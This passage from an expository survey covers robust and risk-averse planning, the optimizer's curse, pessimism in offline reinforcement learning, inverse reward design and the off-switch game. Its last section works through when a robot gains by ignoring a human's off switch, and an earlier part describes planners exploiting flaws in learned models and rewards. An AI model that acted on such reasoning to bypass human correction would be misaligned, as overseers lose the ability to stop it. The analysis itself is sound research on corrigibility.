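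Where there are no records, an expert may be able to supply limits. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2022) presents a planning method and applies it to a drone that weighs between 0.75 and 1.25 kg and flies in gusty wind. The method treats the wind as chance and estimates its effects from samples, but assigns no probabilities to the possible weights. It divides the possible positions and speeds into regions and calculates, for each action, an interval for the probability of ending up in each region that holds for any weight in the range. The resulting controller has a guaranteed minimum probability of reaching the goal safely, at a confidence level the user chooses. In the paper's experiments, controllers built this way coped better with variations in the unknown quantities than controllers that did not account for this ignorance.

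### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation finds the worst case for one state and action at a time. This is valid only if nature can combine these separate choices freely, an assumption called rectangularity. (A rectangle has the same property, since any allowed width goes with any allowed height.)

In an ordinary MDP, the planner can choose its action in each state without restricting its choices elsewhere, which lets the Bellman equation work state by state. Under rectangularity, nature can also make each choice without restricting its others. Nature's problem is then also an MDP, in which it tries to minimize the reward.

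Two versions are common. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature chooses separately for every state and action, as if it saw the action first. In an s-rectangular set, it chooses separately for every state but must commit before it sees the action. Suppose that one of two pipes is certain to fail, with a payoff of −10, and the other is safe, with a payoff of 0. An (s,a)-rectangular planner scores both pipes at −10, because nature can make whichever pipe the planner picks the one that fails. An s-rectangular planner can toss a coin to choose the pipe, which guarantees an expected payoff of −5. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that every optimal policy may have to randomize in this way.

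### What rectangularity costs

Suppose the way down from a roof crosses two ledges. One carries a 20% risk of a fall and the other is safe, but nobody knows which is which. The total risk is 20% either way, so the value of the climb is known. If a fall loses 10 points, that value is −2.

A rectangular set cannot encode the fact that exactly one of the two ledges is dangerous. Either ledge may carry a 20% risk, so the set also includes the case where both do. The planner prepares for that case, calculates a risk of 1 − 0.8², or 36%, and values the climb at −3.6. If calling for help is worth −3 on this roof, the planner calls, although climbing is worth −2 under every table that is actually possible. With ten ledges, one of them dangerous, the true risk would still be 20%, but the planner would calculate 89%.

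The standard method can also prevent a planner from benefiting from what it learns. For s-rectangular sets, it assumes that the set is convex, so any mixture of two admissible tables is also admissible. In Grand-Clément's example, the planner repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other never does, but the planner doesn't know which. If it tosses a coin on the first try and then sticks with whichever action works, it is guaranteed an expected total of 4.29 when γ is 0.9. But if the set includes mixtures, nature can make each action work half the time, so the planner learns nothing from past results and the guarantee drops to 2.37.

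### Hardness, and some weaker conditions

Designers accept these drawbacks because the general problem is hard to solve. If the set is convex and rectangular, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time. Without rectangularity, the problem is NP-hard, a result that Ou and Bi credit to Bagnell and colleagues (2001) and to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013). *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that this holds even when the set is convex.

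Even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard. In Grand-Clément's proof, a traveler moves between towns and earns a point for each visit home. Nature chooses the probabilities of taking each road to keep the traveler away for as long as possible. These choices are linked across towns, because the probabilities of arriving at any town from all the towns must add up to 1. Under this constraint, nature does best with a tour that visits every town once before returning home. Calculating the worst case would therefore reveal whether the map allows such a tour, which is a well-known NP-hard question.

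Making only part of the problem rectangular may not make it tractable. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that finding even a nearly optimal policy is NP-hard when the set of possible transitions is (s,a)-rectangular but the set of possible costs is not.

Some weaker conditions, such as s-rectangularity, do keep the problem manageable. Another, called "lightning does not strike twice", limits how often nature may depart from the expected probabilities in a single run. This solves the problem of the ledges. If both ledges are normally safe and nature may make one crossing dangerous, the planner calculates the correct risk of 20% by including the number of departures so far in the state. However, the model assumes that the planner can see when nature has reached this limit. Someone who has crossed the first ledge safely doesn't know whether it was the dangerous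 one. This matters only if they still have a decision to make, such as whether to call for help before crossing the second ledge.

In r-rectangular sets, the probabilities in every state are known blends of a few unknown distributions, for instance one for wet stone and one for dry. Nature chooses these few distributions, and each choice applies everywhere. Grand-Clément points out that this model is tractable if rewards don't depend on the next state, and that without this condition it can be NP-hard even with only one unknown distribution. When the condition holds, the same choices are the most harmful everywhere, so the worst case is the same as if nature had chosen separately for every state and action. The model is therefore as cautious as a rectangular one, even though it looks less cautious.

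### Caution about chance

A robust planner is cautious about ignorance but not about chance. Rigter explains that it assumes the worst table in the set, then uses the ordinary expected value within that table. If a slippery pipe has a known 8% risk, the planner climbs it, because the expected value of −0.8 is better than the −1 for calling for help. If the risk is somewhere between 0% and 12%, it assumes 12% and calls for help, even though most of that range is below 8%.

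Someone may also want to avoid a gamble with known odds. Rigter's example is an aggressive medical treatment that works best for most patients but harms a few. A patient who will be treated only once may prefer a milder treatment that is slightly worse on average. A planner can represent this preference with a risk measure, which turns a distribution of outcomes into a single score.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes that together make up a chosen fraction λ of the total probability. On the slippery pipe with a 40% risk, the worst half (λ = 0.5) consists of all the falls (40%) and some of the safe descents (10%), so the CVaR is (0.4 × (−10) + 0.1 × 0) / 0.5 = −8.

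An exponential risk measure, also called an entropic one, gives bad outcomes extra weight without a sharp cutoff:

Score = −(1/k) log E[ exp(−k × payoff) ]

A larger k means more caution. This is the cautious counterpart of the formula that made planning as inference seek risks.

| Score for climbing | Known 8% risk | Known 40% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −0.8 | −4 |
| CVaR, worst half | −1.6 | −8 |
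| CVaR, worst tenth | −8 | −10 |
| Exponential, k = 0.1 | −1.3 | −5.2 |
| Exponential, k = 1 | −7.5 | −9.1 |

Only the planner that uses expected value would climb the pipe with the 8% risk. With CVaR over the worst half, the highest acceptable risk is 5% instead of 10%.

CVaR depends only on the fraction of outcomes it averages. A pipe with a 15% risk scores −10 over the worst tenth, the same as one with a 40% risk. Rigter showed that several policies can tie for the best CVaR in an MDP and developed a method that picks the one with the highest expected value.

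### Risk aversion as a worst case

Both risk measures are also worst cases in disguise. Grand-Clément gives the formulas, where P is the planner's own distribution over outcomes and Q is a distorted version of it:

CVaR = min over Q of E_Q[payoff], where Q(outcome) ≤ P(outcome)/λ for every outcome

Exponential score = min over Q of ( E_Q[payoff] + (1/k) × D(Q‖P) )

D is relative entropy, here with natural logarithms. With CVaR over the worst half, nature can at most double the probability of any outcome, so it raises the risk of a fall from 40% to 80%, which gives −8 as before. The exponential measure sets no limit on how far nature can distort the probabilities, but it adds a penalty for the distortion. With k = 0.1, nature's best choice is to raise the risk from 40% to 64%. That lowers the value of climbing to −6.4, and adding the penalty of 1.2 brings the score back to −5.2.

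Replacing the penalty on relative entropy with a hard limit gives a third measure, entropic value at risk. More generally, every risk measure that meets four standard conditions equals the worst expected value over some fixed set of distributions.

So a programmer can often use the same software for both kinds of caution, but the sets represent different things. A robust planner's set represents uncertainty and shrinks with more data, while the set behind a risk measure represents how much the user dislikes bad outcomes and would stay the same size even after thousands of recorded descents.

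When a plan has several steps, the designer also has to decide whether to apply the measure to the whole plan or to each step. Suppose both ledges are slippery, each with a known and independent risk of 20%, so the total risk is 36%. CVaR over the worst half of complete climbs doubles this to 72%, for a score of −7.2. If the planner applies the same measure at each ledge instead, nature doubles each 20% to 40%, the total becomes 64%, and the score is −6.4. The step-by-step version is a rectangular robust MDP, so the robust Bellman equation can solve it. For the whole-climb version, the planner also has to track how much of its allowance nature has already used.

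CVaR can also cover ignorance if the planner calculates it over its beliefs, as Rigter proposes for Bayes-adaptive MDPs. Suppose a fall loses 10 points without being fatal, and the person is committed to climbing down twice. The expected total is −8 whether they use the slippery pipe or the one that may be sound or loose. But the worst half of outcomes averages −13.2 on the slippery pipe and −16 on the other, where a fall on one climb makes a fall on the other climb more likely. CVaR penalizes this link between falls, and the planner doesn't have to specify which part of the uncertainty is ignorance.

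### A set that shrinks as the planner learns

A fixed uncertainty set leaves the planner as cautious after a thousand observations as it was at the start. In August 2026, Ganguly and Křetínský proposed a framework, RATTL, that ties the size of the set to the planner's belief. The planner keeps a probability for each type of environment it might be in. For each action, it averages the predictions of all the types and then admits every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of this average. The distance is:

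Radius = β × entropy of the belief

Here β is a caution setting, and the entropy uses natural logarithms. The set is large when the planner is unsure of the type. As the planner becomes certain, the set shrinks to a single distribution and the planner goes back to maximizing expected reward. The paper proves that the calculated value is at most the average value of knowing the type in advance, and at least the value for a set that stays at its maximum size.

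The paper's worked example is a bridge. Crossing it is worth 100 and falling off loses 1,000. Sprinting costs 1 point, and it succeeds in a benign environment but leads to a fall in an adversarial one. Crawling costs 20 points and always succeeds, so its true value is 80 in both environments. With β = 1, the scores are:

| Belief that the environment is benign | Sprint, expected value | Sprint, RATTL | Crawl, true value | Crawl, RATTL |
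|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −451 | −1,001 | 80 | −682 |
| 85% | −66 | −531 | 80 | −385 |
| 99% | 88 | 26 | 80 | 18 |

At even odds, RATTL gives a score of −682 to an action that cannot fail. The entropy is 0.69, so nature may move up to 69% of the probability from the goal to a fall, whatever the action. This limit, called the radius, depends on how unsure the planner is about the environment, even when the environment makes no difference to the action.

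In this example the mistake doesn't affect the choice. RATTL switches from crawling to sprinting when the belief reaches 1,081/1,100, or about 98.3%. Ganguly and Křetínský note that this threshold is the same for every β and attribute that to the symmetry of the example. The expected value of sprinting also reaches 80 at exactly this threshold, so an ordinary planner with no uncertainty set would switch at the same point, and the extra caution changes only the scores.

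The scores would matter if the agent could also end the task immediately for a payoff of 0. RATTL would then not crawl, giving up a guaranteed 80 points, until it was about 98.6% sure that the environment was benign. A set containing only the predictions of the two types would avoid this, because both predict that crawling succeeds.

The paper also proves that the method is equivalent to CVaR when there are two outcomes, with λ falling as the entropy rises. The proof assumes that the bad outcome already has some probability. At a belief of 85%, sprinting is valued at the average of its worst 26% of outcomes. Crawling has only one possible outcome, so its CVaR is 80 for every λ.

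One defense of the low score for crawling is that there might be a third type of environment, missing from the list, in which crawlers fall too. Ganguly and Křetínský chose the Wasserstein distance so that nature could reach catastrophes to which the estimate gives no probability. But a planner, like the agent with the coin, can become almost certain of a false hypothesis, and then its entropy and the radius are both close to zero. The planner is therefore protected against an unlisted possibility only while it is undecided between the listed ones.

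The figures for the bridge come from solving the equations directly, without any learning runs. The paper reports no large-scale tests, and its exact algorithm works only for a small number of types.

### How much caution is too much?

Rigter states the usual complaint about robust planning, which is that it can sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to do better in a highly unlikely one. The ledges support this complaint, but there the fault lies in the set, which includes a combination that the designer knows to be impossible. Sam's case is different, since every value from 0.5 to 0.9 is a real possibility:

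| True chance of staying healthy after a party | Party when healthy | Always relax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.0 | 32.8 |
| 0.7 | 35.7 | 32.8 |
| 0.9 | 44.1 | 32.8 |

The robust policy gains 2.8 if the risk is as bad as it could be and loses 11.3 if parties are as safe as they could be, so it is a poor choice unless Sam has a reason to expect the worst.

One alternative is minimax regret, which Rigter also studies. For each possible table, the planner calculates how far a policy falls short of the best policy for that table, and it picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Partying when healthy falls short by at most 2.8 and always relaxing by as much as 11.3, so Sam should party when healthy. Minimax regret still agrees with maximin about the original roof, where the risk is between 2% and 40%. Climbing could turn out 3 points worse than calling for help, while calling could turn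 out only 0.8 points worse than climbing, so the person should call.

Another option is to give the planner more information about the set. Ou and Bi describe distributionally robust MDPs, which take a family of probability distributions over the possible tables, as a way to use statistical information and reduce caution. Grand-Clément shows that if a new table is drawn independently at every step, only the average table matters. Suppose the risk on the drainpipe varies with the weather between 2% and 40%, but the person knows that it averages no more than 8%. A planner given only the range calls for help, but one also given the limit on the average can treat 8% as the worst case and climbs.

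## Why search overrates its own plans, and pessimism as a remedy

A robust planner is cautious because its probabilities may be wrong, but a planner that compares many options has another reason for caution. Even if its estimate of each option is right on average, the option it picks will usually turn out worse than estimated, because it is more likely to pick options it has overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They suggest it may be one reason executives distrust their analysts' forecasts, even when the analysts have no bias.

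### The best of many estimates

Suppose ten slippery drainpipes lead down from the roof, each with a 40% risk of a fall, so climbing any of them is worth −4. The person doesn't know this and judges each pipe by eye. The estimates are right on average, but their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The person climbs if any pipe looks better than calling for help, which is worth −1.

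| Pipes examined | Average estimate for the best-looking pipe | True value | Chance that the person climbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −4 | 7% |
| 10 | −0.9 | −4 | 50% |
| 100 | +1.0 | −4 | 99.9% |

Looking at more pipes makes the decision worse. When all the true values are equal, the winner looks better than it is by an average of 1.54 standard deviations among 10 options and 2.51 among 100. The excess keeps growing, though slowly, and reaches about 4.9 among a million. With 100 pipes, the person could notice that something is wrong because no descent can be worth more than 0, but most real problems have no such obvious ceiling.

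In symbols, with V_i for the estimated value of option i:

E[ max over i of V_i ] ≥ max over i of E[ V_i ]

*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages, and relates it to overfitting, where a statistical model fits the noise in its data. Jensen's inequality also explains why the hindsight planner overrated the ledge with three pipes.

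The bias is smaller when one option is clearly the best. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options whose true values are evenly spaced, but their program had an error. Their 2007 correction shows that the bias is larger than they had first reported and shrinks more slowly:

| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment, as published | Corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
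|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior by Bayes' rule before choosing. If the true values vary around a mean m with variance τ, and the errors have variance σ², the corrected estimate is:

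m + [ τ / (τ + σ²) ] × (V − m)

Shrinkage moves every estimate toward the mean, and it moves noisier estimates further. For example, suppose the true values of ten options vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in the estimates also have a standard deviation of 1. The highest raw estimate averages 2.18, but the true value of that option averages only 1.09.

| Prior used for the correction | Average estimate for the chosen option | Average overestimate |
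|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| Correct (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 1.09 | 0 |
| Too wide (mean 0, standard deviation 3) | 1.96 | 0.87 |
| Too favorable (mean 1, standard deviation 1) | 1.59 | 0.50 |
| Too narrow (mean 0, standard deviation 0.5) | 0.44 | −0.65 |

Only the correct prior removes the bias. With 100 options instead of ten, the correct prior still leaves no bias, but the overestimate under the prior that is too wide grows from 0.87 to 1.42.

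If all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinking them doesn't change which option ranks highest, but it can change whether the planner prefers that option to one with a known value, such as calling for help. If some estimates are noisier than others, shrinking can also change the ranking. A commenter on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One is reliably labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each but have noisy labels, the highest of which is 60. Someone who knew that boxes of this kind usually hold about 45 coins would discount the 60 and choose the box labeled 50.

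A designer with records of many similar decisions can estimate the prior from them. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) does this for product experiments at Meta, where the changes a team decides to launch tend to look better than they are. The paper shows that the Bayesian estimate needs no further correction for selection if the experiments test different changes and the prior describes how good such changes tend to be. The estimate does need further correction if a team tests a single change many times and keeps only the successful tests.

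Their method shrinks extreme estimates proportionally less than moderate ones. With a prior mean of 0 and both variances equal to 1, ordinary shrinkage halves every estimate, so 2 becomes 1 and 10 becomes 5. Theirs turns 2 into 1.1 and 10 into 9.6. This makes sense if an estimate of 10 is evidence that the prior was too narrow. If the 10 came from a recording error, the method would leave the error almost uncorrected.

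### Why a wrong prior is not enough

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which several common safeguards fail. The model is accurate, stable and calibrated, treatments in the data were assigned at random, and the analyst splits the sample. Yet the recommended treatment has a predicted outcome comparable to that of the best possible treatment, but its real outcome is zero. This happens because the model is accurate on average over the data, while optimization selects a treatment for which it is far less accurate.

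Abram Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning solves the problem of predictable disappointment. He withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) because it assumes that the prior is correct, or at least that one of its hypotheses is true. Averaging several slightly wrong descriptions gives another slightly wrong description, which may withstand more search before it fails but can still fail badly. He considers calibration more helpful, since an agent that has seen many high estimates turn out too high can learn to lower them. But it can't learn this about extreme values it has rarely met, which a powerful search tends to find.

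### Maximization bias in Q-learning

Q-learning is a standard method of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. The agent stores an estimated value Q(s,a) for each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it moves Q(s,a) part of the way toward:

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

The estimates on the right are noisy, so their maximum is too high on average, and the update passes this error back to the earlier state. If every update adds the same bias b, the total approaches b/(1 − γ), which is 10b when γ is 0.9. Suppose the ten slippery pipes start from a ledge instead of the roof. With the same noise as before, the agent values the ledge at about −0.9 and would rather step onto it than call for help, although the ledge's true value is −4.

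An agent that keeps acting can correct such errors by trying the pipes it overrates. Another remedy is double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010. The agent keeps two sets of estimates, learned from separate experiences. It uses one set to pick the best-looking action in s′ and the other to value that action. Since errors in the second set didn't affect the choice, the ledge gets the correct value of −4 on average. If the pipes differed, the method would tend to value the ledge slightly too low, because the agent would sometimes pick an inferior pipe when using the first set. The method can't correct an error that both sets share.

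### Planners that find the flaws in a learned model

A planner with a learned model faces the same problem on a larger scale, because it can search through a huge number of plans. Suppose a neural network has learned from photographs to predict how safe a drainpipe is. Its predictions may be good for drainpipes. But if the planner applies it to everything attached to the wall, the search may find a television cable that the network wrongly rates as perfectly safe, and the planner will choose the cable.

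Rigter explains that this happens when designers simply learn a model from a fixed dataset and optimize a policy in it. The policy learns to exploit areas that the data don't cover, where the model is inaccurate. Filos calls this effect "overoptimisation" in the thesis *Planning with learned ignorance-aware models* (2022). Small errors can also build up over a long plan, because the model makes each prediction from its previous one. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model can look accurate one step ahead and still distort long-run values enough for a policy to exploit the flaws.

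Learned rewards can have the same defect as learned models. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies planners that optimize rewards learned from human preferences. It derives a limit on how strongly a common sampling-based planner should favor the plans that look best, and a threshold for when it should not search at all.

A stronger search doesn't always do more damage, however. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the return that several planners predicted with the return they then received in a simulated navigation task:

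| Steps planned ahead | Predicted return minus actual return, across planners |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.05 to 2.19 |
| 20 | 2.20 to 2.44 |
| 30 | 2.41 to 2.56 |

Every planner was too optimistic, and more so with longer plans. The paper's main method follows the model's gradients, so it might be expected to find flaws more easily than random sampling does, but the paper found no evidence that it exploited the model more. Part of the optimism came from the value function, which the designers had deliberately fitted to better-than-average outcomes, so not all of it was due to the optimizer's curse.

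### Lower confidence bounds

Pessimism means valuing an action by a low estimate that falls further the less is known about it. The usual choice is a lower confidence bound. For an action that has succeeded in some fraction of n trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives:

Lower bound = observed success rate − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With δ = 0.05, the true success rate is at least this high with 95% confidence. The upper bound adds the same amount instead of subtracting it. Suppose option A has worked in 70 of 100 trials and option B in both of its two trials:

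| Option | Observed rate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

A planner that trusts the observed rates takes B, while a pessimist takes A and would switch only after B had succeeded in nine trials out of nine. A Bayesian's choice depends on the prior. If the prior treats every success rate as equally likely, the expected rates are 0.70 for A and 0.75 for B, so the Bayesian takes B. With a prior worth ten earlier trials, half of them successful, the expected rates are 0.68 for A and 0.58 for B, so the Bayesian takes A.

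A lower bound can also protect against the optimizer's curse without a prior over the true values. With k options, the planner divides δ by k so that all k bounds hold at once with 95% confidence. The option it chooses is then probably at least as good as its lower bound. Comparing more options lowers the bounds only modestly. With 100 options instead of one, A's lower bound drops from 0.58 to 0.51.

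### What pessimism guarantees

Let w_i be the amount that the planner subtracts for option i, and suppose that every true value lies within w_i of its estimate. If the pessimist chooses option c and the best option is b, then:

true value of c ≥ lower bound of c ≥ lower bound of b ≥ true value of b − 2w_b

The loss is therefore at most 2w_b, which depends only on how well the planner knows the best option. A planner that ranks options by their raw estimates has no such guarantee, since it may choose a poor option it has hardly tried.

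In a problem with many steps, the planner subtracts a penalty for each state and action that the records cover poorly. This helps in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent must learn a policy from a fixed set of records. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved that such an algorithm is close to the best possible for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. Its loss matches a theoretical lower limit, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps. *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting* (2021) notes that this result doesn't assume that the records cover every situation. It also credits Rashidinejad and colleagues with an analysis of lower confidence bounds that needs only partial coverage, for problems small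 enough to store in a table.

But other rules also have a good worst case. Xiao and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for a single choice among options with fixed records, optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules all achieve the best possible worst-case loss, up to constant factors. For example, suppose option A is known to succeed half the time and nobody has tried option B. A pessimist takes A and an optimist takes B, but both have a worst-case loss of 0.5, the pessimist if B always works and the optimist if B never does.

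So the case for pessimism has to depend on which problems are likely or important. Xiao and colleagues justify it with a criterion that accounts for how hard it is to predict the best option's value in each problem. The guarantee above suggests a more practical reason. If the records come from people who mostly knew what they were doing, they probably cover the best option well, and the pessimist's loss will be small.

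### When optimism is the better rule

An agent that will choose many times has a reason to choose by the upper bound, which leads it to try B. If B is as good as it looks, the agent gains at once. If not, further trials lower B's upper bound until the agent goes back to A. A pessimist that stays with A never learns whether B is as good as it looks.

Suppose A really works 70% of the time, and the agent tries B ten more times. If B works only 40% of the time, the experiment loses three successes on average. If B works 90% of the time, the agent gains two successes during the experiment and one more for every five later choices. The experiment is usually a good gamble when the agent has hundreds of choices left, but information about B is worth nothing when it has only one.

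The other condition is that the agent can recover from its mistakes. This holds on the low roof but not on the original one, where the first fall is fatal. Optimism therefore suits an agent whose mistakes are recoverable and whose trials provide data it can use later. If mistakes are permanent, the agent should be pessimistic until it gets better data from elsewhere, such as from a human mentor.

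A planner can use both rules for a single decision, since simulated mistakes do no harm. Another commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* suggests examining the best-looking options most closely during the search, trying to prove them bad, and then penalizing any remaining uncertainty when making the final choice.

### Pessimism in learned planners

Two early systems from 2020 applied pessimism to learned models. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, divides situations into known and unknown ones, and ends a simulated run with a large penalty when it enters an unknown one. Either method would reject the television cable, but only if it detects that the model is uncertain about cables. If all the networks in an ensemble predict that the cable is safe, neither method applies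 a penalty.

Rigter's RAMBO makes the model pessimistic by training it to predict bad results for actions the records don't cover. This approximates a robust MDP.

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, applied a similar idea to driving. Each network in an ensemble scores a plan by how likely an expert driver would be to follow it. In their illustration, one network's favorite plan and another's are both catastrophic, while a third plan is acceptable to all the networks. The planner finds this third plan by scoring each plan with the network that likes it least. In a test on recorded drives in Boston, the average distance from the driver's actual path was:

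| How the planner combines the networks | Average error (meters) |
|---|---|
| One network only | 3.64 |
| Highest score | 3.53 |
| Average of the log scores | 3.39 |
| Lowest score | 3.29 |

Pessimism did best, but even the most optimistic combination beat a single network, so some of the gain came from using an ensemble. The test measured prediction errors on recorded drives, where a bad plan couldn't cause a crash.

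### Bayesian planning without added pessimism

Pessimism can also prevent an agent from discovering a better option. Ni, Derman and colleagues demonstrate this with two slot machines in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025). The agent has records of only the first machine, which pays out half the time, and then gets 100 plays. If the penalty for uncertainty is large enough, it always plays the first machine. A Bayesian agent briefly tries the second and then settles on the better one. This earns it much more than the pessimistic agent if the second machine is better, and slightly less if it is worse. These are good conditions for exploring, because a bad play loses little and every play provides data.

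Their system, NEUBAY, extends this to simulated robots. It trains 100 models on the records and treats them as equally likely. For each simulated run, it picks one model at random and uses it until the run ends. The policy has a memory, so it can learn during a run which kind of world it is in.

Without a penalty, NEUBAY needs another way to control overestimated values, and the researchers found one in longer simulated runs. After a run of H steps, the estimated value of the starting point is:

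sum of the H simulated rewards (discounted) + γ^H × Q at the end of the run

Most of the overestimation comes from Q. With γ = 0.99, Q has a weight of 95% after 5 steps but only 13% after 200. NEUBAY therefore lets a run continue until the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the records. When the researchers instead cut runs off at the 90th percentile of that disagreement, severe overestimation returned and the average score on 12 walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, where 100 is roughly expert performance. Stopping runs when the models disagree too much is also a form of caution, although it subtracts nothing from the reward.

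On those 12 datasets, NEUBAY did better than MOPO (average score 70.3) and RAMBO (68.9). A newer pessimistic method, VIPO, did best, with 83.6. Across all 33 datasets, NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7, though only three of these gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality behavior. On datasets with medium-quality behavior, it was among the best on 5 of 7 with moderate coverage but only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage.

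Ni and colleagues also added a penalty for uncertainty to NEUBAY and left everything else the same:

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL benchmark | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL benchmark | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Finding a way through a maze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The averages hide large differences. On one dataset from a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8, so a designer who rules out pessimism in advance may miss a large gain. The best size of penalty also varied between datasets. Ni and colleagues followed common practice and chose settings for each dataset by testing the policy in the real test environment, which a designer with only fixed records can't do. They want future versions to choose settings from the records alone, and they suggest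 restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

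## Asking for help, deferring and limiting action

A pessimistic planner lowers its estimate of any action it knows little about, but it still has to do something. Many agents can also ask a person for help or hold back. Doubt alone doesn't always lead an agent to do either, because an agent can be very unsure about its objective and still behave exactly as if it were certain.

### Uncertainty about the reward

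*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who writes a reward function for a robot. She wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible, and she pictures only maps of dirt, grass and targets. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered.

Their method treats the reward function as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she probably wrote one that leads to good behavior on the maps she had in mind:

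P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp( β × E[true reward of the resulting behavior on those maps] )

A larger β means Alice makes fewer mistakes. Since her maps contain no lava, her choice is equally likely whether she would hate lava, love it or not care. The robot therefore learns what she thinks of grass but remains completely unsure about lava.

Suppose the direct route takes 5 steps and crosses one lava tile, while a detour takes 9 steps. Each step loses 1 point, and the robot considers three rewards for the lava tile equally likely:

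| Reward for the lava tile | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| +10 | +5 | −9 |
| Average | −5 | −9 |
| Worst case | −15 | −9 |

A robot that maximizes expected reward drives across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that maximizing expected reward across possible reward functions is the same as maximizing the average of those functions. The average for lava here is 0, so the robot plans as if Alice had written 0 for lava.

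To avoid the lava, the robot also has to be averse to risk. In the paper, it samples possible reward functions and plans for the worst of them. The robot reliably avoided lava in simple tests where it had a separate sensor reading for each kind of ground. It did much worse when a classifier first labeled every tile as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to infer what Alice wanted from behavior planned on the labeled tiles, which made it harder to tell where its reward estimates were uncertain.

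The same caution would make the robot avoid a giant pot of gold. In the table, if the tile is worth +10, the detour scores 14 points less than the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving this.

Worst-case planning over rewards also needs a reference point. Suppose action A is worth 5 under one possible reward function and 1 under another, while action B is worth 2 under both. Alice's preferences depend only on the difference between the actions' values, so the designer can choose where to put zero. If B counts as zero, A is worth 3 or −1, and the cautious robot chooses B. If A counts as zero, B is worth −3 or 1, and the robot chooses A. The reference point acts as a default. If the reference point is the robot's starting position, a very unsure robot will try to stay where it is, which is safe only if staying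 there is harmless.

### The off-switch game

Uncertainty about the reward can also matter to an agent that isn't averse to risk, if somebody can tell it more. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

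Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows whether the action is good and always decides correctly:

Act at once: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1

Let the human decide: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The difference of 0.6 is the value of the information in the human's decision. The paper proves that waiting for such a human is never worse than either of the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. But if something switched the robot off at random, as a lightning strike might, waiting could never beat the better of those two options.

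Real people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly 20% of the time, deferring is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 × (−2) = 0.44, which is still better than acting. The result changes as the robot becomes more confident:

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a human who errs 20% of the time | Highest error rate at which deferring is still best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.44 | 46% |
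| 90% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 18% |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.74 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.79 | 2% |

Above about 89% confidence, the robot does better by its own calculation if it ignores this human. Sometimes it should, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But if the robot is 95% sure when the evidence supports only 70%, its overconfidence will lead it to act, for a true expected value of 0.1, when deferring would have given 0.44.

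When the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives the advantage of waiting as:

σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot)

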